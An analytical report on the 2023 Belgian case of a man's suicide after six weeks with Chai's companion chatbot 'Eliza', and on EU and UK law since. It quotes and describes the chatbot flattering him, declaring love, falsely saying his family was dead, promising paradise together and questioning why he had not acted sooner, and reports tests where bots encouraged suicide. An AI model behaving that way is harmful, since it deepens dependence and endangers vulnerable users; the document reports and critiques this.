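# European responses to chatbot-linked suicide since the Belgian Chai case

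## What happened in the Belgian case, and how did people respond?

In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot on a smartphone app called Chai. His widow told the story to the Belgian newspaper La Libre, which published it on 28 March 2023 using the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire for the couple. The family was one of the first to publicly link a death to a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. ChatGPT was then four months old, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Within ten weeks, a member of the Belgian government, a group of academics and a European consumer federation had called for action, and Belgian authorities had received two complaints against the app's maker.

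Eliza was a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant rather than a tool for tasks or information. Dewitte, in *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, puts Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI in the same group. In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote an earlier program called ELIZA, which did little more than turn users' words back on them. The human habit of reading understanding into such programs is still called the "ELIZA effect".

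### How Chai worked in 2023

Chai Research, a firm in Palo Alto, California, with a handful of employees, was the app's provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. It began with GPT-J 6B, a six-billion-parameter language model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to use. Chai's engineers then trained it further on novels and other literature. According to the company's technical paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), they had tried ordinary conversational data but found the replies bland.

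Users built characters on top of this model. *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023) describes the settings: a name, a welcome message, a "memory" holding the bot's style and its attitude to the user, and a "prompt" that sets the scene. Anyone could publish a finished character for others to talk to. Chai encouraged this with a public ranking of the most popular bots, ordered by user engagement and average conversation length. The ranking gave users who wanted a high place a reason to write characters that people found hard to stop talking to.

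The company built the same goal into its software. For each user message, the software generated several candidate replies (four in the standard setting), scored them with a second, smaller model and sent the highest-scoring one. Chai had trained the scoring model on millions of logged replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. Irvine and colleagues compared users who got the scored replies with users of the plain chatbot. The average conversation was up to 70 per cent longer with scored replies, and in a thirty-day test the share of new users still coming back at the end rose by about 30 per cent relative to the plain version.

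Under that labelling rule, the system would have recorded a reply as bad if it had persuaded a user in crisis to close the app and telephone someone. It is not public whether the scoring model was running behind the bot Pierre used, so the paper is evidence of what Chai was trying to achieve that winter, but it cannot be used to explain any single line in his logs.

### Pierre and Eliza

Claire dates the first signs of trouble to about two years before the death. Pierre worked as a researcher in the health sector and had begun a doctorate at his employer's suggestion. According to La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), he set the thesis aside after a disappointing publication and started reading about climate change, which became, in Claire's word, an obsession. He withdrew from his family. He stopped believing in any human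 solution to global warming and put his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He also became very religious. Claire had pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department during a bad period a year earlier, well before he found the chatbot, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or prescribe treatment.

The conversations with Eliza filled the last six weeks of his life. Claire knew that Eliza was a chatbot and at first paid little attention, though she saw him typing more and more frantically on his phone and laptop. She compares the bot to a drug that he took morning and evening and could no longer do without. This is a fair description of emotional dependence, an attachment to a chatbot so strong that the user struggles to do without it. She and her relatives found and read the logs, saved on his devices, only after his death.

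La Libre's journalists also read the exchanges. By their account, these began as a rational discussion of overpopulation, the limits of growth and what technology might do about them. Eliza's replies almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. The replies later became stranger. When he worried about what would happen to his wife and children, Eliza replied that they were dead. Another reply read "I feel that you love me more than her", and a third promised that the two of them would live together in paradise. Claire says the relationship turned mystical at some point, and that Pierre suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence.

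The newspaper printed the last exchange, in which the chatbot sent questions about why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and whether he still wanted to join it. He answered that he did. He also wrote that he had been suicidal once before, after receiving a Bible verse from Eliza that he took as a sign. Nothing in the printed exchange directed him to help.

Several errors entered the story as it spread. The most common was that Eliza ran on ChatGPT. La Libre's own introduction said that Eliza used "ChatGPT technology", and headlines elsewhere repeated the name, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had no part in it. The Brussels Times corrected its article the next day, although the web address still contains "ChatGPT". Inquirer's *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* says the bot suggested the sacrifice, while Claire attributes the idea to Pierre. The Markup's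 *In AI We (Don't) Trust* presents the line about paradise as the chatbot's answer to suicidal thoughts, but La Libre places it among the declarations of love and doesn't mention such a prompt. The last two changes are small, but both make the bot look more like an instigator than the original report does.

It is also unclear who wrote the Eliza character. Eliza was the name of Chai's default bot, but Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) found that a search in the app also brought up several user-made Elizas. Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics at Vlerick Business School and who put the family in touch with La Libre, suspected that somebody was amusing himself at Pierre's expense. In an interview by Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, she cited exclamations such as "Oh, God no…" as signs of this. She first imagined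 that developers were typing in real time, but dropped that idea after reading their discussions, which forbade it. She then suspected that they had fed in extracts of human dialogue. Her evidence is thin, because a model trained on novels and screenplays will produce such exclamations without human intervention.

### Did the chatbot cause his death?

Claire has no doubt that her husband, Pierre, would be alive without Eliza. According to La Libre, the psychiatrist he saw occasionally agrees, and Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* repeats this. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told Le Soir that an extremely strong emotional dependence had led the father to suicide.

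Some Belgian journalists were less sure that the chatbot had driven Pierre to act. Some had known of the case for weeks but had not reported it because they could not examine the link independently. They had asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had earlier psychological problems, a psychosis, or medication that might have affected his behaviour. By their account, these questions were refused as intrusive and sensational. They also noted that little of the six-week conversation had been published. On their reading, the published excerpt shows that the chatbot did not stop him, but not that it drove him to act.

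These objections are serious. The public evidence comes from a grieving widow and from logs that a single newspaper examined, and the psychiatrist's opinion appears secondhand in one sentence. De Ketelaere, the outside expert who interpreted the logs for readers, had also brought the story to the press and would soon file a complaint against the company. The account may still be true, but nobody without a stake in the matter has published an analysis of the full record. Chai could have supplied one, since it stores all conversations on its server.

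Pierre's earlier distress offers another explanation for his death, but it would also have made him easier to influence. Even if he was already ill, isolated and frightened about the climate, the chatbot could still have contributed to his death. Claire acknowledges the bad years but claims he would have survived them. His remark about the Bible verse is the strongest support for her claim in the printed logs, because in it he connects a suicidal episode with Eliza. Because he took a chatbot's output for a sign, the remark is also the best reason to want an answer to the journalists' question about psychosis.

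If the excerpts are authentic and representative, the logs show that the chatbot's replies reinforced his beliefs and that the conversation continued through open talk of suicide. I think these replies probably contributed to his death. People who knew him believe he would otherwise have lived, but the logs cannot confirm that.

A court or public investigator with access to medical records and Chai's data might have tested that judgement. The reports by La Libre, Belga and Vice mention no inquest, prosecution or civil claim. They date from the first days of coverage, so later proceedings are possible, but the campaigners who took up the case afterwards refer only to their own complaints to regulators.

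### Chai's response

Chai's founders did not dispute that their product was involved. William Beauchamp told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" once it heard of the death, and that a helpful text would now appear beneath any message touching on something unsafe. The Markup reported the wording as "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help." His co-founder Thomas Rialan declined to blame EleutherAI, saying that Chai itself had done all the optimisation to make the chatbot more emotional and engaging.

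Before this change, reporters at the Flemish newspaper De Standaard, whose article is translated in *chatbot convinces belgian to commit suicide* (2023), built a bot called Shirley and posed as a depressed user. Some early replies tried to cheer them up, but later ones encouraged suicide, and the app never referred them to a helpline. They sent Rialan a screenshot, and a few days later he sent one back that showed the new warning under the conversation. Vice's reporters then tried the updated app, and it still produced very harmful content when they explicitly asked for help in dying.

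In June 2023 the company published a fuller account of its precautions, which does not mention the death. In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai screens new characters. The system runs thousands of logged conversations through each one, an automatic classifier checks the replies, and Chai discards characters that look unsafe. To measure progress, they calculated the share of words in each day's conversations that appeared on a list covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and they concluded that the model was safe to deploy. This is a poor way to detect a case like Pierre's, because the promise of a shared life in paradise contains no word that such a list would obviously catch.

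### From a minister's statement to two complaints

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's State Secretary for Digitalisation, had met the family the week before the story appeared. On 28 March he called the death a serious precedent and said that the immediate task was to identify the responsibilities behind such an event. He added that no technology could allow "content publishers" to avoid their responsibility. It is unclear whom he meant, because Chai's text came from a model that one organisation had built and another had retrained, and an anonymous user might have written the chatbot's personality. Michel also set up a working group to propose changes to the draft AI Act.

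De Ketelaere was more specific in her interview of the same day. She said the chat should have stopped, or warned Pierre, as soon as the word suicide appeared, and she called for the EU to move chatbots into the Act's "high risk" or "unacceptable" category. On 31 March a group of Belgian academics published an open letter on manipulative AI.

On 12 April, the consumer federation BEUC took the matter to the Consumer Safety Network, which brings together national product safety authorities. It also wrote separately to the network of consumer protection authorities. The letters covered generative AI broadly, including ChatGPT. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that BEUC wanted the authorities to investigate the risks of these systems "as a matter of urgency" and warned that children were more vulnerable to them. BEUC repeated the request some time later in *Consumer groups call on regulators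 to investigate generative AI risks*.

Only the two Belgian complaints targeted Chai itself. Dewitte and De Ketelaere filed the first with the Belgian data protection authority on 15 April, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Chai had no office in the EU, but the GDPR also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. They argued that because Chai had no EU office, the Belgian authority could act without waiting for a lead regulator in another member state.

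Much of the complainants' case concerns ordinary data protection failings. They argued that Chai had no valid legal basis for processing users' conversations and that its privacy policy did not mention this processing. The policy used the word "may" 68 times. An analysis of the app's traffic on 5 April found advertising trackers that collected data including a phone's exact location. The app stores listed Chai for users over 17, but the app did not check anyone's age. Rialan had told a newspaper in 2022 that its audience was "mostly teenagers". The complainants could cite Italy's order against Replika two months earlier, which rested partly on the same lack of age checks.

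Dewitte and De Ketelaere argued that the GDPR obliges every company to identify the risks of its data processing and take measures against them, and pointed out that those risks include physical harm under the regulation. They said Chai had shown no sign of any such analysis before release and had patched the app only after the press took an interest. This is a broad reading, because the GDPR requires a formal impact assessment only where the risk is high. But they also argued that an innovative technology with many vulnerable users would need the formal assessment anyway. If the authority had agreed, Chai would have had to consider what its bots might do to a suicidal user such as Pierre before offering them in Belgium.

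The second complaint went to the economy ministry on 3 June and treated the chatbot as an unsafe product. Belgium's Code of Economic Law requires producers to ensure that products and services are reasonably safe in foreseeable use. Safe AI Companion Collective's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) argues that the app's wide availability potentially puts every group of the population at risk, especially minors and emotionally unstable people, who are more easily influenced by a chatbot. It also argues that the danger of incitement to self-harm is out of proportion to the limited risks the law allows. Because no safety standard for chatbots existed, the campaigners relied on the Commission's 2004 guidelines on dangerous consumer products and the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The ethics guidelines are weaker support because they are voluntary. The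 campaigners added that Chai gave no adequate warning of what its bots might write, and that advertising friendship without disclosing the product's main risks was a misleading commercial practice.

Neither complaint depended on proving why Pierre died. A regulator can find that a company skipped a risk assessment or sold an unsafe service without deciding what one user would have done otherwise, which is the question with the weakest evidence. But neither complaint sought compensation for Claire. The first asked for limits on Chai's data processing and a fine, and the second asked for an investigation and protective measures by the minister.

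Dewitte said they had chosen Chai over its competitors because it left part of the safety work to independent developers and rewarded them for engagement. He hoped regulators would require a risk assessment before companion chatbots could be made available. In September 2025 the website of the Safe AI Companion Collective still listed both complaints as lodged, with no outcome, and no decision by either Belgian authority has been found. In April 2025 the office of US Senator Peter Welch announced that he and Senator Alex Padilla had written to Chai, Character.AI and Replika with questions about the risk of self-harm and suicide among young users.

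## Do EU bans on manipulative AI cover a chatbot like Eliza?

Neither Belgian complaint could rely on the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain AI practices began to apply on 2 February 2025, nearly two years after Pierre's death. The bans do not cover what Chai did that winter, but they would apply to any company offering the same product in the EU today, including one in California. Two of the bans concern manipulation. A chatbot like Eliza could plausibly breach Article 5(1)(a), on harmful manipulation, but Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerable people, fits less well.

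### The wording of Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) concerns AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, which means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

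Article 5(1)(b) instead applies if the system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It again requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Both bans require a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation, through the changed behaviour, to the harm.

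The first draft, which the European Commission published in April 2021, was much narrower. Its manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. It would not have covered Eliza, because Pierre could read every word on his screen. In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed extending the ban to systems that distorted behaviour, even if nobody intended them to. In June 2023, eleven weeks after La Libre published Claire's account, the European Parliament voted to add manipulative and deceptive techniques.

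No public document found credits the Belgian case with Parliament's change, though the dates suggest a link. Others had already asked for a broader ban. An article by Matija Franklin and colleagues, "The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods", appeared on 21 March 2023, a week before the La Libre story (cited in Krook (2025), *Manipulation and the AI Act*).

### Do flattery and declared love count as a technique?

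The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main aid to interpreting these terms. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission writes that the scope of the bans "should be interpreted narrowly" because they carry the Act's highest fines.

"Purposefully" is the hardest word in the ban to apply to Eliza, because nobody has suggested that Chai wanted to hurt its users. Under Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the provider need not have intended significant harm, which removes part of the difficulty. The guidelines go further and count a technique as manipulative if someone designed it to steer people's behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, or if it "objectively" aims to do so. On this reading, no human has to intend the manipulation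 either. A system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or from a training method that rewards replies people rate highly.

A company's lawyers could fairly object that the recital deals with intent to harm, not intent to manipulate, and that "purposefully" seems to add nothing if the ban also covers accidental manipulation. The Commission partly accepts this and excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

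Chai would struggle to call Eliza's behaviour incidental, because its co-founder had acknowledged optimising the chatbot to be more emotional and engaging. It is not publicly known whether the company's reply-scoring model was running behind Eliza. If it was, Chai had deliberately built a system that favoured whatever kept Pierre talking, even if nobody at the company intended it to use affection or flattery.

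One example in the guidelines is an AI companionship app that imitates human speech and emotion and uses "emotional cues" to influence users' feelings and opinions, "making those users emotionally dependent on the service". The Commission names suicidal behaviour among the harms that could follow. The example comes close to covering flattery and declarations of love, which the guidelines do not list as techniques.

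Later in the same document, the Commission gives an example of a companionship system that the ban does not cover. This system also has human-like features, and it uses affective computing, which is software that detects or imitates emotion. The provider has added these "to make the system more appealing", and users become more engaged. The system is still lawful because it does not use other manipulative practices that are likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

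The software in the two examples could be almost identical. The examples differ in its likely effect on people, which a provider may not learn until they have used it for weeks. They therefore give a company little help in deciding how affectionate its chatbot can legally be. Eliza's replies fit the prohibited example better, since they promised a shared life in paradise and compared Pierre's love for the bot with his love for his wife.

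Eliza's false statements, such as telling Pierre that his wife and children were dead, might also count as deception. Under the guidelines, a system can use deceptive techniques even if nobody intended it to, but there is an allowance for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by accident. The allowance is strongest where the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. Chai could not easily claim it if the Belgian campaigners were right that the app did not adequately warn users about what its bots might write.

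### Distortion, harm and foreseeability

Significant harm is the easiest element of the ban to satisfy. The European Commission treats death and irreversible injury as clearly above the threshold, and gives the example of a chatbot that "promotes self-harm to users or incentivises them to commit suicide".

Showing that Pierre took a decision he would not otherwise have taken is harder, and the public evidence is thinnest on this point. But an enforcement authority would have an easier task than a court deciding why he died. It would need to show a plausible link between the technique and the behaviour, and the effects need not have happened yet if the system is capable of producing them. An authority could therefore test the app, as De Standaard's reporters did when they posed as a depressed user, without reconstructing Pierre's last six weeks.

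Authorities should normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches, but the Commission allows them to consider a specific individual where the manipulation is highly personalised. A chatbot that answers each user's own fears seems an obvious case, and assessing its effect on the individual would let an authority take account of how distressed Pierre already was.

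Chai's best defence would be that Pierre's distress had causes outside the chatbot. According to the guidelines, a provider might not be "in a position to foresee if a person may get depressed" because of events in their private life outside their interactions with the system. Pierre's fears about the climate began well before he started using Eliza. But he wrote to the chatbot about wanting to die, so the danger became visible in the conversation.

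Chai would also struggle to claim that it had never considered self-harm, because that was one of the subjects it used to measure its safety updates. The company could present those updates as the preventive measures expected under the guidelines, but journalists' tests in 2023 suggest that they were inadequate.

### Would Pierre count as vulnerable?

Article 5(1)(b) protects only people whose vulnerability comes from one of its listed grounds. Pierre was in his thirties, so his age would not qualify him, and he had a job as a researcher. The European Commission expressly excludes "grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person", although exploiting them may still breach Article 5(1)(a). The Commission would presumably treat fear of climate change the same way.

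Disability is the only ground that might apply. The Act takes its definition of disability from EU accessibility law, which covers long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, hinder a person's full participation in society. Chronic depression could qualify, but a few weeks of despair would not. In a 2013 employment case, *HK Danmark*, the Court of Justice held that even a curable illness can amount to a disability if it limits a person for a long time.

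Pierre's troubles lasted two years, which might be long enough to count as a disability, but nobody has published a diagnosis. An authority would also have to show that Eliza exploited the disability. If Eliza agreed with all its users in the same way, Article 5(1)(a) would probably apply instead, because under the guidelines it takes precedence when a manipulative practice works regardless of a person's particular vulnerability.

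### Krook's objection about long conversations

Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, doubts that the Act will prevent this kind of harm. He argues that a chatbot can worsen someone's mental state over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. It can pick up a user's mood and repeat it back, and the user comes to trust it as an adviser. Krook writes mainly about therapeutic chatbots but cites the Belgian case as an example. He says the chatbot encouraged the man to kill himself and meet it in heaven, which is more definite than La Libre's account of the logs.

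Krook also argues that disclosure labels do little to help. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but he says users become attached anyway and labels may even deepen their trust. He cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which some participants still took a chatbot for a human after being told what it was. That finding is about mistaken identity more than attachment. Joseph Weizenbaum's account of the original ELIZA is more relevant, because he was startled by how deeply people became involved with it.

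The Belgian case supports Krook's view of labels. Pierre hoped that Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence, so he apparently knew it was an AI and would have learned nothing new from a label.

The best reply is that neither ban requires the harm to come from a single message or a label to be missing. Krook concedes that the Act covers significant harms that accumulate over time. The European Commission writes that psychological harm may build up without being immediately apparent, and tells authorities to consider cumulative effects. It adds that a system's capacity to distort behaviour can be enough regardless of when the harm occurs, and gives addiction-like behaviour as an example. In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission also accepts that a chatbot may manipulate people who have seen a label, and that the ban can then apply.

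This reply answers Krook's objection to the legal text, but in practice someone still has to notice a pattern spread over six weeks of private messages, and usually only the provider holds them all. Claire read the logs only after her husband had died. Article 5 forbids the harmful result but does not specify how companies should monitor for growing dependence. A chapter heading in BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) also refers to the "feeble safeguards of the AI Act".

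### Why companion chatbots are not high-risk

The Act's high-risk category would fill part of this gap. Providers of high-risk systems must identify foreseeable risks, test the system before release, keep logs and monitor it afterwards. The Belgian complainants wanted something close to this from Chai, and one of them, Mieke De Ketelaere, called in 2023 for chatbots to be classed as either high-risk or banned.

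Legislators did not put companion chatbots in the AI Act's high-risk category. An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as certain medical devices and toys. Otherwise, its intended use must appear in Annex III, which covers fields such as education, hiring, policing and migration but not companionship. Annex III does include emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, which excludes a chatbot that detects sadness in typed words.

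How a chatbot is regulated therefore depends heavily on its provider's stated purpose. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may be selling a medical device. Chai advertised friendship, but depressed people also used the app. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the fields already listed, so a general category for companion chatbots would probably need new legislation.

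Reclassification would have no immediate effect. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments passed in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for many systems to 2027 and 2028. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, conclude that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions, though the AI Act and other digital laws may apply to them.

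### Fines, enforcement and the 2026 amendment

A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. Chai had a handful of employees in 2023, so the lower limit would probably have applied to it. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million, for example, would risk at most €700,000. Regulators could impose these fines only from August 2025, six months after the bans took effect.

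National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules, enforce the bans. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the European Commission, which can decide whether the system is a prohibited practice. The July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, a larger role in enforcement. Claire could complain under these rules, but a fine would not compensate her.

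The same amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added two bans to Article 5. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that they cover AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, and neither concerns emotional dependence.

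### The EU KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, does mention emotional dependence. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

Article 14 of the proposal covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sets out its main duties. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They could not use what a minor had written in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. They would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards,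 although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. A company of Chai's size in 2023 would have had that exemption, even though dependence often becomes visible only after release.

This answers Krook more directly than anything in Article 5, because it targets the design of the relationship and does not require proof of significant harm. Its central test is still vague. Roeingh asks how a provider can tell when ordinary attachment becomes dependence, and notes that a chatbot can feel like a friend simply by being consistently agreeable. He adds that the article does not expressly address model training, which can produce this agreeableness. The article might cover Chai's reply-scoring system more easily, because that system chose among replies while people were using the app, which would arguably count as system behaviour.

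The proposal is for minors, but it could protect some adults by default. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the proposal's design duties would apply unless the provider has established, by checking or estimating age, that the user is over 18. Chai made no such check in 2023, so under these rules it would have had to give Pierre the same protection as a teenager. If it had confirmed his age, it could lawfully have offered him the unrestricted version, and only Article 5 and the EU's general data protection and consumer rules would have applied.

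The proposed EU KIDS Act sets no minimum age for chatbots comparable to the one for social media. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions how well this difference fits children's behaviour. In a June 2026 YouGov survey of French families, 14 per cent of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. As of early November 2026, the Act still needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council to become law.

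The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adults as well. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban traders from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A company like Chai would be a trader, so the ban could cover its app, but it is less clear that a chatbot's replies count as part of an interface. The rule is also part of consumer law, which mainly concerns economic decisions such as buying or subscribing.

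The proposal's general test of unfairness covers more kinds of vulnerability than Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act. It includes any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which might cover Pierre's situation even without a diagnosis. Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions on the proposal when the Commission published it, and its rules would apply only twelve months after the proposal enters into force.

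## Which chatbots does the UK's Online Safety Act reach?

People in the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, cannot rely on the AI Act. Their nearest equivalent is the Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023, seven months after La Libre published Claire's account. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. Like Article 5, it is ex ante regulation, but Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines, so a company's duties depend on the kind of service it runs. If a man in Pierre's position had used Chai in Britain after March 2025, when the duties on illegal content took effect, the Act would probably have covered the app, though even Eliza's last messages probably would not have counted as illegal. Many other companion chatbots would have fallen outside the Act.

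### Ofcom's letter of November 2024

Ofcom explained how it reads the law in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), published on 8 November. Two incidents prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character, and his mother had sued the provider. A week before the letter, Ofcom learned that users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people and dead children. The children included Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14 after seeing self-harm material online, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16 by two other teenagers.

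Ofcom's letter was meant to "remind" companies of what the Act already covered, and it made no new rule. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons called it a "valuable reminder" in the firm's article *Online Safety Act duties cover gen-AI and chatbots, Ofcom confirms*. Ofcom cannot extend the Act, and a court could reject Ofcom's interpretation of it.

The letter describes four ways for a chatbot to fall under the Act, two of which depend on the definition of a user-to-user service. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) defines this as a service where content that one user generates, uploads or shares "may be encountered by another user". An app meets the definition if people can share a chatbot's output with each other, for instance in a group chat that includes the bot, or if they can build chatbots and offer them to other users. It is enough that another user could encounter the content, even if nobody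 reads it, as the law firm Winston Taylor explains in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026).

A chatbot that searches more than one website or database is a search service. Ofcom's example is a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums. Any service whose chatbot can generate pornography must use "highly effective" age checks to stop children from seeing it.

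Providers of user-to-user and search services have to assess the risk of users meeting harmful content, take proportionate measures against it, and make illegal posts and material harmful to children easy to report. The draft codes of practice that Ofcom cites in the letter call for a named person accountable for compliance, a trained and adequately staffed moderation team that takes illegal posts down quickly, and a usable complaints process. A platform that allows the most harmful kinds of material also needs age checks. Companies had until mid-March 2025 to complete their first assessment of illegal content.

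The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A firm as small as Chai was in 2023 could therefore in theory face a far larger fine than under Article 5.

### Chai's library and a private chatbot

Chai let users publish characters for others to talk to, which closely matches the "chatbot library" in Ofcom's letter and appears to make the whole app a user-to-user service. Being based in California would not exempt it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that a foreign service has sufficient links with the UK if people there can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Chai would then have owed Ofcom a written assessment of the illegal content its characters might produce, which is close to what Dewitte and De Ketelaere wanted from it in Belgium.

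A company may write a single character itself and let each user talk to it privately. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover such a chatbot if it does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Winston Taylor reach the same conclusion about Replika, which they compare to a computer game whose players never meet.

The Online Safety Act treats chatbots differently depending on whether other users can also talk to them, because it deals mostly with content that passes between people. The danger in Pierre's case came from a long private exchange with software, and his six weeks with Eliza could have been identical whether or not strangers could also talk to it. A provider could escape the user-to-user duties by closing its library of shared chatbots without changing any of their replies, while a homework helper that searches the web comes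 under the Act. The UK government concedes that some chatbots remain unregulated "due to certain technicalities of the way that the service operates" although they pose a risk.

The same distinction may also separate Chai's user-made bots from its own. Ofcom counts text from a user-made chatbot as user-generated content. But Pierre may have been using Chai's own default Eliza, and Winston Taylor argue that the output of a chatbot the provider controls is not user-generated. On that view, Chai might have to consider its default bot in a risk assessment, but it would have no duty to act on the bot's messages.

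The Act may not cover even a user-made Eliza. It includes content that a user generates by applying software or an automated tool. The character's author wrote a few settings, but Chai's model generated the sentences, and the author presumably never saw Pierre's conversation. The author plausibly "applied" the tool, and Ofcom assumes something like this in its letter, but a provider could contest it.

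### Can a chatbot illegally encourage suicide?

The Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime in England and Wales to do something capable of encouraging another person's suicide, with the intention of encouraging it. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that this is one of the Act's "priority offences", against which companies must take proactive measures. If a person had sent Pierre the last messages that La Libre printed, a prosecutor would have to show that they intended to encourage his suicide, but a language model has no intention that a criminal court would recognise.

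Under the Act, content from a bot can amount to an offence. Winston Taylor point out that this covers the conduct but leaves the state of mind unresolved. Section 192 partly addresses this. Providers must treat content as illegal if they can reasonably infer every element of the offence, including intent, and for a bot they should consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control it.

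Intent can be inferred when an author designs a character to urge people towards suicide, but it is hard to infer in Eliza's case. Her author may have wanted only an affectionate companion, Chai wanted longer conversations, and there is no sign that either wished Pierre dead. Winston Taylor thinks intent is easier to attribute where a bot follows fixed rules than where an AI model produces unpredictable replies. If nobody's intent can be inferred, the content is not illegal, and the provider has no duty under these rules to remove it.

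Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* describes chatbot material that encourages suicide as dangerous but not illegal, and calls this a gap in the current rules. That description is too broad, because the same words can be criminal when a person writes them. It does fit a case like Pierre's, where no one wrote the words with the necessary intent.

A duty to take content down would also have come too late for the Belgian man, because only he could read Eliza's messages and he had already read them. Winston Taylor call Ofcom's takedown and complaints measures "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots and suggest borrowing from the methods platforms use for live video. De Ketelaere's proposal that the chat stop or warn the user at the first mention of suicide would fit the problem better.

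The Act protects children more broadly. A service they are likely to use must keep them from material that promotes suicide, even if the material is legal. Given Chai's teenage audience, this duty would probably have applied to its user-made bots. But Chai could have checked ages and left the adult version unchanged, as under the proposed EU KIDS Act.

### New powers since 2025

In April 2025 Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity named after Molly Russell, called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused". He said the regulator had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the duties on illegal content at all, The Star reported in *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025). This was a little unfair, since Ofcom's 2024 letter says they can in some cases, but the letter doesn't address the question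 of intent. An Ofcom official later acknowledged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, according to MLex.

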